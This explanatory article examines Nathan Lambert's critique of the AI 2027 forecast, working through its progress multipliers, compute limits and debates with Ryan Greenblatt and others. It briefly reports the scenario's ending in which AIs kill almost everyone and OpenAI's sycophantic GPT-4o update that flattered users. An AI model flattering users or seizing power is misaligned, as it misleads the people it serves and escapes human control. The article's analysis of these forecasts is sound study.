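# Nathan Lambert's critique of the AI 2027 scenario

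## The forecast Lambert was answering

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who led post-training, the later stages of training a language model, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. On 30 April 2025 he published *State of play of AI progress* in his newsletter, Interconnects, to explain why he did not expect the AI 2027 forecast to come true. He agreed that AI would make AI research easier and faster, but he thought it "very unlikely" that progress would go from twice to a hundred times its normal speed within a few years.

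*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had appeared four weeks earlier. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month from the middle of 2025. OpenBrain's AI systems first help its researchers, then outdo them, and by December 2027 they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. They wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on and its AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control. Lambert disputed an earlier part of the story, the takeoff, which is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or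 less.

His own work is close to that part. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it reliable. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers and train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions and works more reliably. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL is easiest where attempts are easy to score and the scores are hard to dispute, as with code that either passes its tests or fails them.

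Lambert came to language models from reinforcement learning, which he studied for his doctorate at Berkeley. He wrote in *Farewell Ai2*, a later Interconnects post, that he joined Ai2 in October 2023 and the next year gathered a team for Tülu 3, a project to post-train the base version of Meta's Llama 3 better than Meta had. The Tülu 3 paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on answers that a program can check. He also worked on Olmo, Ai2's family of open models, and left the institute in June 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. By his own account, Ai2's models performed far below the frontier, so he was not writing as an insider at one of the leading companies, but he had years of practice at the kind of work that AI 2027 predicts AI will take over.

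### From coder to superintelligence

The reasoning behind AI 2027 centers on software. Companies improve AI by using more computing power (compute) and by finding better algorithms, and AI 2027 estimates that each accounts for about half of current progress. New chips take a long time to produce in quantity, but a company can use a better training method almost at once. If AI systems could find these better methods, each generation would help develop the next on hardware the company already owned, a process called a software-only intelligence explosion.

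The usual objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a fixed stock of chips would hold back even brilliant researchers. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander conceded that this is partly right, but answered that smarter or faster researchers can find many small ways to get more out of the same compute. Those gains compound, and when the team worked through their effects, they got a takeoff of about a year.

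*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides the path to artificial superintelligence into four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the coding work of AI research as well as the company's best engineer and thirty times faster. The company must also be able to run thirty such agents for every human researcher, at that speed, with 5% of its compute. People still decide what to code. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including research taste, the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and a superhuman one is twice the gap between a superhuman one and the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead in every cognitive task.

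The table gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for each milestone, with the dates from the branch in which OpenBrain races on.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Research time to the next milestone, humans alone | Calendar time to the next milestone, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5x | 4 years (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 years |
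| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250x | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000x | – | – |

The progress multiplier measures how much faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than it would without it. If one week with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. It covers only algorithmic progress, at essentially fixed training compute. In the online text of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 5, because compute keeps growing at its normal rate. The multiplier also includes the time experiments take to run, so a claim about it is much stronger than a claim about how fast AI can produce text.

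### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster. They estimate that research overall would speed up only 5x, because it would still have to wait for experiments and for people to think about the results. The 5x comes from using the chips better. They estimate that a company with unlimited fast coders could put all its compute into the most important project for a while (1.5x to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), catch bugs early and stop failed runs (1.2x to 2x), and test more things at once (1.1x to 1.5x). They also apply a discount because identical copies of the coder share blind spots. The product is 5.8x, which they round down to 5x and call "just a guess".

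For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a company whose staff all work thirty times faster on the same chips. Each person then has a thirtieth of the compute per subjective hour. Extrapolating from informal polls of researchers, they suppose that this cuts the pace to about 22%, which leaves a net speedup of roughly 7x (30 × 0.22). They multiply by 3 for having thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then reduce the result for lack of diversity and arrive at 26x. They also get 24x by a separate method, adjusting the answers of five current or former employees of frontier companies.

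They also applied the factor-by-factor method that had produced the 5x estimate to the superhuman AI researcher. It gave 417x, which they set aside as too high. They list this among the limitations of the 5x estimate, and it ought to lower confidence in that number, since the same method fails at the next milestone.

The evidence is weaker at higher capability levels. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. Eight people answered, and their median answer for research taste alone was about 3.25x. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, so they square the figure to get about 10, then multiply 25x by that to get 250x. This assumes that better taste keeps speeding up research at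 the same rate well beyond the range anyone has observed. Their reasons include seeing no sign of returns flattening among the best humans, but they are still extrapolating from eight answers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 4 years from coder to researcher blends three cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one. In another 55% of cases, the missing skills need new training environments, which humans would take perhaps 2 to 5 years to get right, depending on how much compute the training needed. In the remaining 30%, the gap is a scientific problem. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has a comparable check for whether research contributes to the field, and solving that might take new methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would take about 5 years, because the field has overcome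 similar barriers in years rather than decades.

### How a multiplier shortens time

If humans alone would need H years of work to cross a gap, and the multiplier at each point in that work is m, the calendar time is the integral of 1/m over those H years. For example, if humans alone would need roughly 5 years to get from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, a constant 5x multiplier would reduce that to 5/5 = 1 year.

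But the AI is improving along the way. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 5x to 25x as the work gets done, the integral becomes

T = 5 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(25/5) = 0.8 / 1.61 ≈ 0.5 years,

or about 6 months. This is an illustration and not the authors' simulation, which draws its inputs from wide distributions. It does come close to their results, though. With the medians from the table, the same formula gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16 years for the three gaps, where the simulation gave 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16. (The 15% chance that the first gap is zero accounts for part of the difference there.)

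The first half of the work takes about 4 of the 6 months and the second half takes less than 2, because the multiplier is lowest at the start. So the length of this step depends heavily on how much a superhuman coder speeds up the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland put that at 5x, which they call a guess.

The later steps depend on AI being able to choose experiments as well as code them. The human-only times in the table add up to 118 years of research, which would take nearly 24 years at a constant 5x, too slow to be called an explosion. To fit that research into about one year, the multiplier has to keep climbing, and AI 2027 projects 25x and beyond only once AI can do both.

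### What the authors did and did not claim

All the dates in the takeoff forecast are conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) separately estimates when one would arrive, and its estimates are later. Lifland's median was 2030, Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of a group of professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch was 2033. Their models still had 2027 as one of the most likely single years, because a distribution with a long tail of late dates can peak in 2027 and put half its weight after 2030.

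Alexander said much the same on the day of the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and the others, Alexander included, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and partly because, as Lifland told the podcast AXRP (2026), shifting the whole story by a year or two would have been a lot of work. In January 2026, after several newspapers had reported that the team was confident of 2027, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave the April 2025 medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Both have since revised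 their dates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were also unsure how fast takeoff would be. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, and their 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Someone who only doubts that superintelligence will exist by December 2027 therefore agrees with most of the people who wrote AI 2027. Lambert doubted the date and also thought the large multipliers themselves were unlikely, though he described his essay as a critique of AGI discourse in general more than of this forecast.

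Lambert's summary of the numbers was loose, but it did not inflate the forecast. In Interconnects he wrote that AI research was supposed to become "2X, then 4X, then 100X, and finally 1,000X" as productive as today. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5x in early 2026 and reaches 2x with later versions of the same model. It is 3x in January 2027, 4x in March (5x in the supplement), 10x in June, 25x in August and about 50x in September. Lambert's first two figures match the story. His 100x and 1,000x match none of the four milestones, but the published multiplier passes both on its way to 2,000x at superintelligence and then 1,000,000x by 2035. He also correctly noted that the speedup was meant to include experiment time.

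The word "productive" obscures the fact that the multiplier measures the relative speed of progress, not how far progress can go. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under ordinary human research. At 100x, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in all before the methods ran into diminishing returns and hard limits.

Going from 4x to 100x also skips the months that most of the disagreement is about. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI coders are superhuman, but its human scientists still supply the research taste, which has been hard to train into the models because feedback is slow and data are scarce. In the scenario, the AIs have research taste by August, five months later.

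## Lambert's case from the practice of training models

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs acquire research taste in about five months. Much of Lambert's essay explains why he thought that kind of judgement would be hard to automate. He makes five arguments, and two of them bear directly on the progress multiplier: research depends on much more than code, and companies that are short of chips won't let AI researchers spend billions of dollars' worth of compute on their own. His points about benchmarks, the breadth of current AI and reinforcement learning are context. They explain why he thought people were reading too much into recent progress, and because he was criticising AGI discourse in general, they rarely engage with AI 2027's numbers. (Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who replied in the comments on Interconnects, also took the points about benchmarks and breadth as background.)

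### Benchmarks as training goals

AI researchers tend to publish benchmarks that the leading models fail at first but nearly solve about 18 months later. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that companies treat these tests as training goals, and that such jumps would justify much more optimism about AI progress if companies had never prepared for them. Companies can't train on the test questions, so they spend thousands to millions of dollars on new data that looks practically identical. His examples were FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very hard tests on which leading models initially scored 0–5%. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 20%, and their developers had had time to add data in the right format. He concluded that AI was improving at a steady rate on the tasks people measured, while spreading to new ones.

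Lambert's own team had run into this problem. For *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), they wrote some of their training data around IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. They generated 29,980 examples covering all 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval, and built a second test with 52 new constraints. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on the new test.

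The new constraints may be harder (one requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet). But the team also trained a version without its synthetic data for instruction following, maths and coding. That version scored 53.6% on IFEval, compared with 72.8% for the version trained with the data, and 18.0% on the new test, compared with 17.6%. The synthetic data therefore raised the IFEval score by 19 points without improving the score on a very similar test.

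Maths data had a different effect. Without it, the model scored 8 points lower on MATH, a set of competition problems that the team used during development, and 9 points lower on another maths test that they had kept aside. Training towards a benchmark can therefore produce a real skill, although a steep rise in benchmark scores doesn't show by itself that AI is improving faster in general.

This matters for predicting when a superhuman coder will arrive, if forecasters extrapolate the date from benchmark scores. It doesn't change the multipliers in AI 2027, which aren't based on benchmarks.

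### Closed games and open research

DeepMind's AlphaGo became much better at Go than any human, and some people expect RL to do the same for AI research. Lambert thought the comparison failed because AlphaGo only had to play Go. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so every game gives a clear signal to learn from. AI research and software engineering aren't bounded in this way, and it's often hard to check whether work is good. Developers can clearly measure some parts of training, such as a model's prediction error (called its loss) or how much text it processes per second, but Lambert didn't think these limited progress in 2025. He expected AI to become reliable at many tasks rather than vastly superhuman at a few.

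He also borrowed the complexity brake from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen and Mark Greaves disputed Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a technological singularity by 2045 in an essay. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Their main case was the brain, but Allen thought the brake applied to AI research too, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). AI Impacts, which collects arguments about AI timelines, found this hard to assess because Allen had no comparable measures of progress. Without them, knowing that a field is slow and has far to go doesn't tell you whether it will reach its goal by a given date.

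Lambert's version is about products. GPT-4 was a single set of weights that answered every query, while the ChatGPT of 2025 also needed search, code execution and memory. He argued that each improvement makes less difference as a system gains more of these layers. He limited this claim to systems with the same running costs, because he expected developers to solve many problems simply by using a thousand times more inference.

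Growing difficulty prevents a fast takeoff only if it outpaces the AIs' improvement at research. AI 2027 already assumes that each step takes far more research than the one before. Lambert's argument is a reason to doubt the forecast's numbers, but he doesn't estimate how quickly the difficulty rises.

### What reinforcement learning can teach

In early 2025 many people hoped that RL would carry models from maths and code into every kind of task. One proposal was to keep training models while people used them. Lambert was confident that developers would manage this, and thought the main problem would be finding time for the usual safety training. He was much more doubtful about training one model to act in many different domains. He expected that to go like robotics, where progress is "a slow grind".

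One difficulty is that domains have different action spaces, the sets of things a system can do. A chatbot produces words and a robot arm moves its joints, so developers must either translate every task into language or change the model's outputs. Equipment also degrades and conditions change, so a model needs constant retraining just to maintain its performance. Lambert pointed to two DeepMind projects, Gato, which handled tasks in several domains, and RT-X, which controlled several kinds of robot. He called both breakthroughs with major caveats.

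He thought that the RL of 2025 mainly taught models to use longer reasoning in subjects already covered in pretraining. He later described an experiment that fits this view. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, an Interconnects podcast from mid-2025, he said he had worked on a paper in which training Alibaba's Qwen models on random rewards raised their benchmark scores, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. He attributed this to the training algorithm amplifying whatever the model already did most often. If Qwen reasoned in a useful way two thirds of the time, a small push from training made it do so more often, which raised its score.

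RL had narrow effects in Tülu 3 as well. Lambert and colleagues trained their smallest model on about 30,000 problems with checkable answers. It gained 3.3 points on grade-school maths, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval, the three benchmarks they were targeting. Its average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.4, and its safety score fell by 1.7. But these experiments were small by the standards of the leading companies. Taylor, a former Meta researcher, warned in the same podcast that most academic work on RL used too little compute to show what matters at scale.

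A software-only intelligence explosion doesn't need robots, because AI research happens on computers, mostly in text and code. Action spaces and drift are therefore mainly reasons to expect slower effects on the physical economy. The argument affects the multiplier only if research taste is also hard to teach with RL. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for that possibility too.

### What researchers do besides coding

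Lambert's main objection in Interconnects is that AI 2027 misjudges what holds research back. He argued that compute efficiency and the difficulty of implementing ideas would have to be the only bottlenecks for progress to speed up as much as it predicts.

He doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but it's simple. Suppose that AI makes a share p of research work s times faster and leaves the rest at human speed. If the two kinds of work have to follow one another, the overall speedup is

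S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI takes over a fraction p of the work, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the AI gets. A 5x speedup requires AI to take over at least 80% of the work, 25x requires 96%, and 100x requires 99%. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on something AI can't speed up, the limit is 10x.

Lambert thought that a large part of the research couldn't be sped up by AI. Researchers explore the data, build up intuitions and launch "yolo runs", which are big training runs based on a hunch. AI could launch such runs too if given the compute, he argued, but it wouldn't have the same motivation for them. He expected AI to go through quick cycles of trial and error, aimed at narrow signals like loss or a benchmark score. He thought this would make models a bit better, but doubted that it would produce the kind of idea that led OpenAI to train GPT-3 or to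 scale up RL for its reasoning models, o1 and o3. Training a model on ever more coding problems, he wrote, was as likely to narrow its abilities as to give it scientific perspective. He also quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made any discoveries.

Taylor described o1 differently in Interconnects, as essentially the kind of RL that he and Lambert had been doing two years earlier, plus very good base models and enough experiments to find a recipe that worked. He thought even research that looks novel depends more on persistence than on inspiration. Lambert replied that college rowing had taught him much the same about hours and talent. If they're right, an AI that runs experiments tirelessly could do more of the research than the essay suggests, although it would still need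 the chips to run them on.

### Two examples from post-training

Lambert particularly emphasised data. Post-training had used the same loss functions for years, he wrote, and improved mostly through clever use of data from bigger, stronger models. His first example of how messy this work is came from Tülu 3, where a small set of synthetic instruction-following data also improved maths and reasoning. He called this "a lucky find", and someone trying to improve maths would have been unlikely to start with such data.

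The published results support this only in part. The set was small, at about 3% of the 939,344 examples in the first stage of post-training. But at that stage Lambert and colleagues report only the effect of removing it together with the synthetic maths and coding data. MATH then fell slightly, from 31.5% to 30.1%, while grade-school maths rose from 76.2% to 76.8% and BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 67.9% to 68.3%. The average over twelve benchmarks fell by 1.5 points, but this was entirely due to the drop in IFEval, and the model did very slightly better on average on the other eleven.

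Results from the next stage, training on pairs of answers, give Lambert more support. The team tried adding synthetic pairs for instruction following, maths and coding, and only the instruction-following pairs raised the average score. The maths pairs didn't improve maths. But in another mixture, adding the instruction-following pairs lowered the average from 62.27 to 61.99, and the team left them out of the 70-billion-parameter model. None of these tests isolates a gain in maths or reasoning, so Lambert may have been thinking of unpublished experiments.

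The results support his broader claim that data has unpredictable effects, but they don't show that discovering those effects takes human intuition. The team worked out which data helped by training on many mixtures and comparing the scores, and AI coders could run the same comparisons if they had the compute. They might need a lot of it, because the scores are noisy. When the team changed only the random seed in the first stage, the 70-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

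Lambert's second example was a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, released only days before he wrote. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Lambert took this as a sign of how easily post-training goes wrong, and doubted that AI supervision could monitor a model's "vibes".

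OpenAI's explanation, published two days after his essay, fits this well. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch.

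In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thought this was typical of researchers, who are used to improving scores and tend to trust them over a gut feeling. He argued that training on human preferences would never be fully solved and needed "a qualitative eye, deep intuition, and bold stances".

An automated researcher that optimised the same scores could easily have made the same mistake. But humans made this one, after other humans had warned them, and OpenAI's fix included adding sycophancy tests to the release process. Once developers can measure a failure, AI can help prevent it. The failure also concerned how a chatbot responds to its users, which may have little to do with how well a model does research inside a company.

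Lambert's argument implies that the multiplier will stay low as long as humans have to supply the judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume much the same, and their larger multipliers depend on AI acquiring research taste. To rule out their takeoff, Lambert would need to show that AI will take much longer to acquire it than they think. His examples make a good case that judgement matters, but they give little indication of how many years it would take to automate.

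### Who gets the chips

AI systems that were good at research would still need compute for their experiments. In Interconnects, Lambert thought it unlikely that companies would give them free rein over billions of dollars' worth, because every leading laboratory was already short of compute. He wrote that most of it goes to fairly predictable improvements for the next model.

He suggested that outsiders could check this by watching how companies divide their compute. If a little more compute for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority. If research's share of compute shrinks relative to inference while companies build more data centers, they presumably don't expect such returns. He saw some early signs of this. Meta had used only 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs, or 4%, to train Llama 3. OpenAI kept complaining that demand was overloading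 its chips. Microsoft had frozen some data center construction, though he noted that this could have many causes.

The Meta figure is weak evidence, since it covers one training run and leaves out the experiments that came before it. Lambert's test also works only for inference that serves customers, and the word covers more than that. AIs doing research would run on inference, and RL uses a lot of it too, because the model has to generate answers before they can be scored. Finally, companies' spending in 2025 reflected the returns to research led by humans. Greenblatt objected on Interconnects that those returns could change once AI does the research.

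Another reason Lambert expected compute to be the limit was that progress so far had followed it closely. He allowed that superhuman coding might keep progress fast for another few years as compute became more expensive, but he expected saturation after that. AI 2027 assumes that compute explains half of past progress. If it explains more, better algorithms matter less. For example, if algorithms were responsible for only a fifth of past progress, making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast would make AI improve 2.8 times as fast overall, instead of about 5 times.

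### What he predicted

Lambert expected a great deal of progress without "an obvious acceleration". He thought one could even argue that research was slowing down after the first gains from longer reasoning, but that it would take years to know. The table lists this prediction with the essay's other checkable predictions.

| Prediction | Time frame | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No obvious acceleration in AI progress | None given | Capabilities clearly improving faster than before |
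| AI helps humans with research, with no autonomous takeoff | The next few years | AI running most of a company's research without human direction |
| Many tasks that worked 1–5% of the time become about 95% reliable | A few years | Most of those tasks still failing often |
| AI far surpasses people at coding tasks, but software remains subject to much the same constraints | A few years | AI changing the basic nature of the field |
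| RL brings better search and coding agents, but no general action-taking model | None given | RL teaching models entirely new domains |
| Research gets a shrinking share of compute relative to inference | During the current build-out | Companies moving compute from customers to research |

Some of these predictions wouldn't settle the dispute, because AI 2027 also implies that unreliable tasks become reliable and that AI far surpasses people at coding. The prediction about acceleration does separate the two views, but Lambert never says how much acceleration would count as obvious. OpenBrain's multiplier is 3x in January 2027. If algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress would then be about twice as fast, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is obvious. At the 25x that AI 2027 projects for August, it would be about 13 times as fast, which would be hard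 to miss.

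## The replies and Lambert's later arguments

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks a software-only intelligence explosion is likely and wrote the fullest reply to Lambert. In his comment on Interconnects, he called AI 2027 aggressive but plausible and argued that it already accounts for much of what Lambert says. AI 2027 gives a superhuman coder a multiplier of only 5x and reserves 25x for AI that beats humans at all of AI research, including messy work with data and the search for new paradigms. In his summary of the forecast, a fifth of the company's chips could run 200,000 copies of such an AI at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million workers. A multiplier of only 25x therefore already assumes steeply diminishing returns to extra labour.

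Lambert had written that research could speed up this much only if compute efficiency and implementation were the sole bottlenecks. Greenblatt thought this mattered for the coder's multiplier but not for the later ones, which assume only that far better and faster researchers would greatly speed up the work. He thought the remaining disagreement was about numbers. He guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up research about 3x. He expected that people working without AI, on a fixed stock of chips, would need 3 to 10 years, not 30, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

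The table shows how long that step would take if the multiplier rises exponentially as the work progresses. Greenblatt gave no final multiplier, so his rows use AI 2027's 25x. The last two rows illustrate a more sceptical view. Their inputs aren't Lambert's, because he gave none.

| Case | Multiplier at the start | Multiplier at the end | Research time, humans alone | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
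| AI 2027, roughly | 5x | 25x | 5 years | 0.5 years |
| Greenblatt, short | 3x | 25x | 3 years | 0.4 years |
| Greenblatt, long | 3x | 25x | 10 years | 1.4 years |
| Illustration: more research needed | 2x | 25x | 15 years | 2.7 years |
| Illustration: more research and a low ceiling | 2x | 4x | 15 years | 5.4 years |

Greenblatt's lower multiplier still gives a fast or nearly fast takeoff. Even with 15 years of research to do and a coder that only doubles the pace, getting from that coder to an AI better than any human researcher takes less than three years. It takes more than five only if the final AI speeds up progress by 4x or less.

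Lambert answered in the same thread. He agreed that he expected a smaller speedup from coders and a longer gap after them, and said the rest of the forecast followed from the 5x figure, which he didn't believe. He also thought the estimate of five human years wasn't well grounded. Greenblatt agreed but knew of no better way to estimate it. Lambert then said he thought multiples in research speed come from compute rather than ability. Greenblatt wasn't sure what this meant, and wondered if Lambert thought even arbitrarily good researchers working 100 times faster would make little difference. If so, his view resembles the last row of the table, but Lambert didn't elaborate.

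### Whether training can teach research taste

Greenblatt first supported his estimate of 3 to 10 years with a historical comparison. The field went from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and he thought the gap between coder and researcher looked much smaller. He conceded that growing compute drove much of that progress. This weakens the comparison a lot, because his estimate is for people working with a fixed stock of chips.

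Greenblatt's other reasons concerned training. A company can measure whether an AI's idea improved a small model, and reward the AI when it did. It can also train AIs to predict the results of training runs. Current models already generalise quite far beyond their training, and he expected this to continue. Lambert replied that he didn't think current gains were producing models with better scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt thought this might be a major crux of their disagreement.

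Greenblatt gave a fuller account in the summer of 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. He said a developer could give an AI eight GPUs and have it train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible, then do the same with image classifiers, video generators and many other small models. He thought this kind of work was in some ways even better suited to RL than mathematics is. A researcher trying to halve training time can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is. Separate improvements to training also usually add up. He said AIs could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers aren't very useful.

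The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that such exercises would lead an AI to something like scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. Greenblatt answered that ideas in machine learning are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that people can explain scaling laws very quickly. He thought AIs were more likely to lack taste about the details of experiments and a feel for which training approaches would work. Lambert describes much the same weakness, but the two disagree about whether small exercises can teach the missing skill. Greenblatt expects its transfer to real research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

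On the Dwarkesh Podcast he put full automation of AI research at around 2030 or 2031, so he doesn't expect AI 2027's dates to hold either. His median estimate was that the following year would bring four or five years' worth of progress at the recent pace, with compute growing, so the figure isn't comparable to the 118 years of human-only research in AI 2027. But he also expected AI to outdo people at every job within about a year after AI research is automated, which would still be a fast takeoff.

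### Whether the research would pay for itself

Greenblatt found Lambert's point about scarce chips hard to reconcile with the scenario. If AI researchers were making extremely fast progress, he wrote on Interconnects, they would save far more compute than they used. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year, depending on the task. If a company uses half its chips to serve customers and a better algorithm cuts the compute needed tenfold, it can provide the same service with 5% of its chips and use the other 45% for research.

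Greenblatt took his figures from a graph in Lambert's essay. Lambert had used the graph to argue that falling costs show technology becoming efficient at known tasks, not intelligence taking off. Even if Lambert is right about that, the savings would still pay for the research, though companies would keep only part of them if cheaper AI attracted more customers. Greenblatt's answer also assumes that AI researchers make rapid progress, which Lambert doubts. Greenblatt recognised this and suggested that they really disagreed about the returns to AI research once AIs do most or all of it.

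### The authors' answers to other critics

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander don't appear to have answered Lambert by name. When Lifland discussed useful critics on AXRP, he mentioned Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, who had both found problems in the timelines forecast. But in a round-up of reactions a few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project responded to people who had made arguments similar to Lambert's.

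Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who gave Lambert feedback on a draft of his essay, called AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture that expresses Lambert's argument about bottlenecks. If 90% of research goes 100 times faster, research as a whole goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9 times faster. Newman thought the forecast needed a speedup of about 250x, which would require AI to speed up at least 99.6% of the work. He expected at least one bottleneck to get in the way.

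The AI Futures Project endorsed Greenblatt's reply to Newman. Greenblatt imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, thinking 1,000 times faster. He expected pure mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, because the copies could do everything that human mathematicians do. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of AI research, so no part would have to wait for slower human work. But AI researchers, unlike mathematicians, need compute for experiments. Greenblatt agreed that this bottleneck could be very important, and said that Newman should have argued from it directly.

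Lambert did argue from compute, so this reply doesn't fully answer his argument. His examples about data and intuition are about how long it would take to build a superhuman AI researcher, which the definition of one doesn't show.

Greenblatt thought that better taste and flawless implementation could get more than 100 times as much out of the same experiments. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company is 10 times better at using compute than the median one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by that factor twice over would be 100 times better than the best employee. But in Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll, the estimated gap in research taste was only about 3.25x, and the same calculation then gives about 10x. Greenblatt's figure may cover more than taste, but the two estimates imply very different limits on what an AI could do with a fixed number of chips.

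Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that AI progress would slow itself down. He expected start-ups to turn into corporate service providers, the public to turn against AI, and customers' use of AI to take compute away from research. Lambert had also made the last point. The AI Futures Project agreed that these effects were real, but said that in its scenario most of the development happens privately, before AI spreads widely. Leicht had anticipated this reply and argued that companies need successful products to keep attracting investment. The project answered that an intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long. It cited Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never released a product.

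That answer works only if the takeoff is short. Investors might fund one closed year, but they would be much less likely to fund five. Five years would also give the pressures Leicht and Lambert describe time to build up. So the reply can't count as separate evidence for a fast takeoff.

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained raised a problem closer to Lambert's work on data. He expected AI to beat people on all public benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but thought it would still lack data that only specialist companies own or top researchers know to look for. Its performance would be incredible in most areas, with odd weaknesses that specialists had to fix. Lifland had pointed him to the timelines forecast, which estimates how long closing the gap between benchmarks and real work would take. The host replied that it didn't account for this kind of data.

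### Lifland's later model

Lifland's team has since changed how it models the step from coder to superintelligence. On AXRP, he said the new model separates coding from research taste because he thinks a very fast explosion would come mostly from taste. If taste stays at today's level, even unlimited coding labour speeds up progress by only about 15x. Better taste has a larger effect because it multiplies the value of every experiment, so a company with taste five times as good learns five times as much from the same compute.

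Whether progress then accelerates depends on two numbers. Every time software becomes ten times more efficient, the resulting AIs have better taste, which multiplies the pace of useful research by 10^M. But making software ten times more efficient requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. If R is the accumulated research, it follows that

dR/dt ∝ R^(M/β).

Growth is faster than exponential if M is greater than β. For example, suppose that β is 2, so that each tenfold gain in efficiency needs 100 times as much accumulated research. If M is 3, research becomes 1,000 times faster after each gain, and the next one takes a tenth as long. If M is 1, research becomes only 10 times faster, and the next gain takes ten times as long. (These values are for illustration.)

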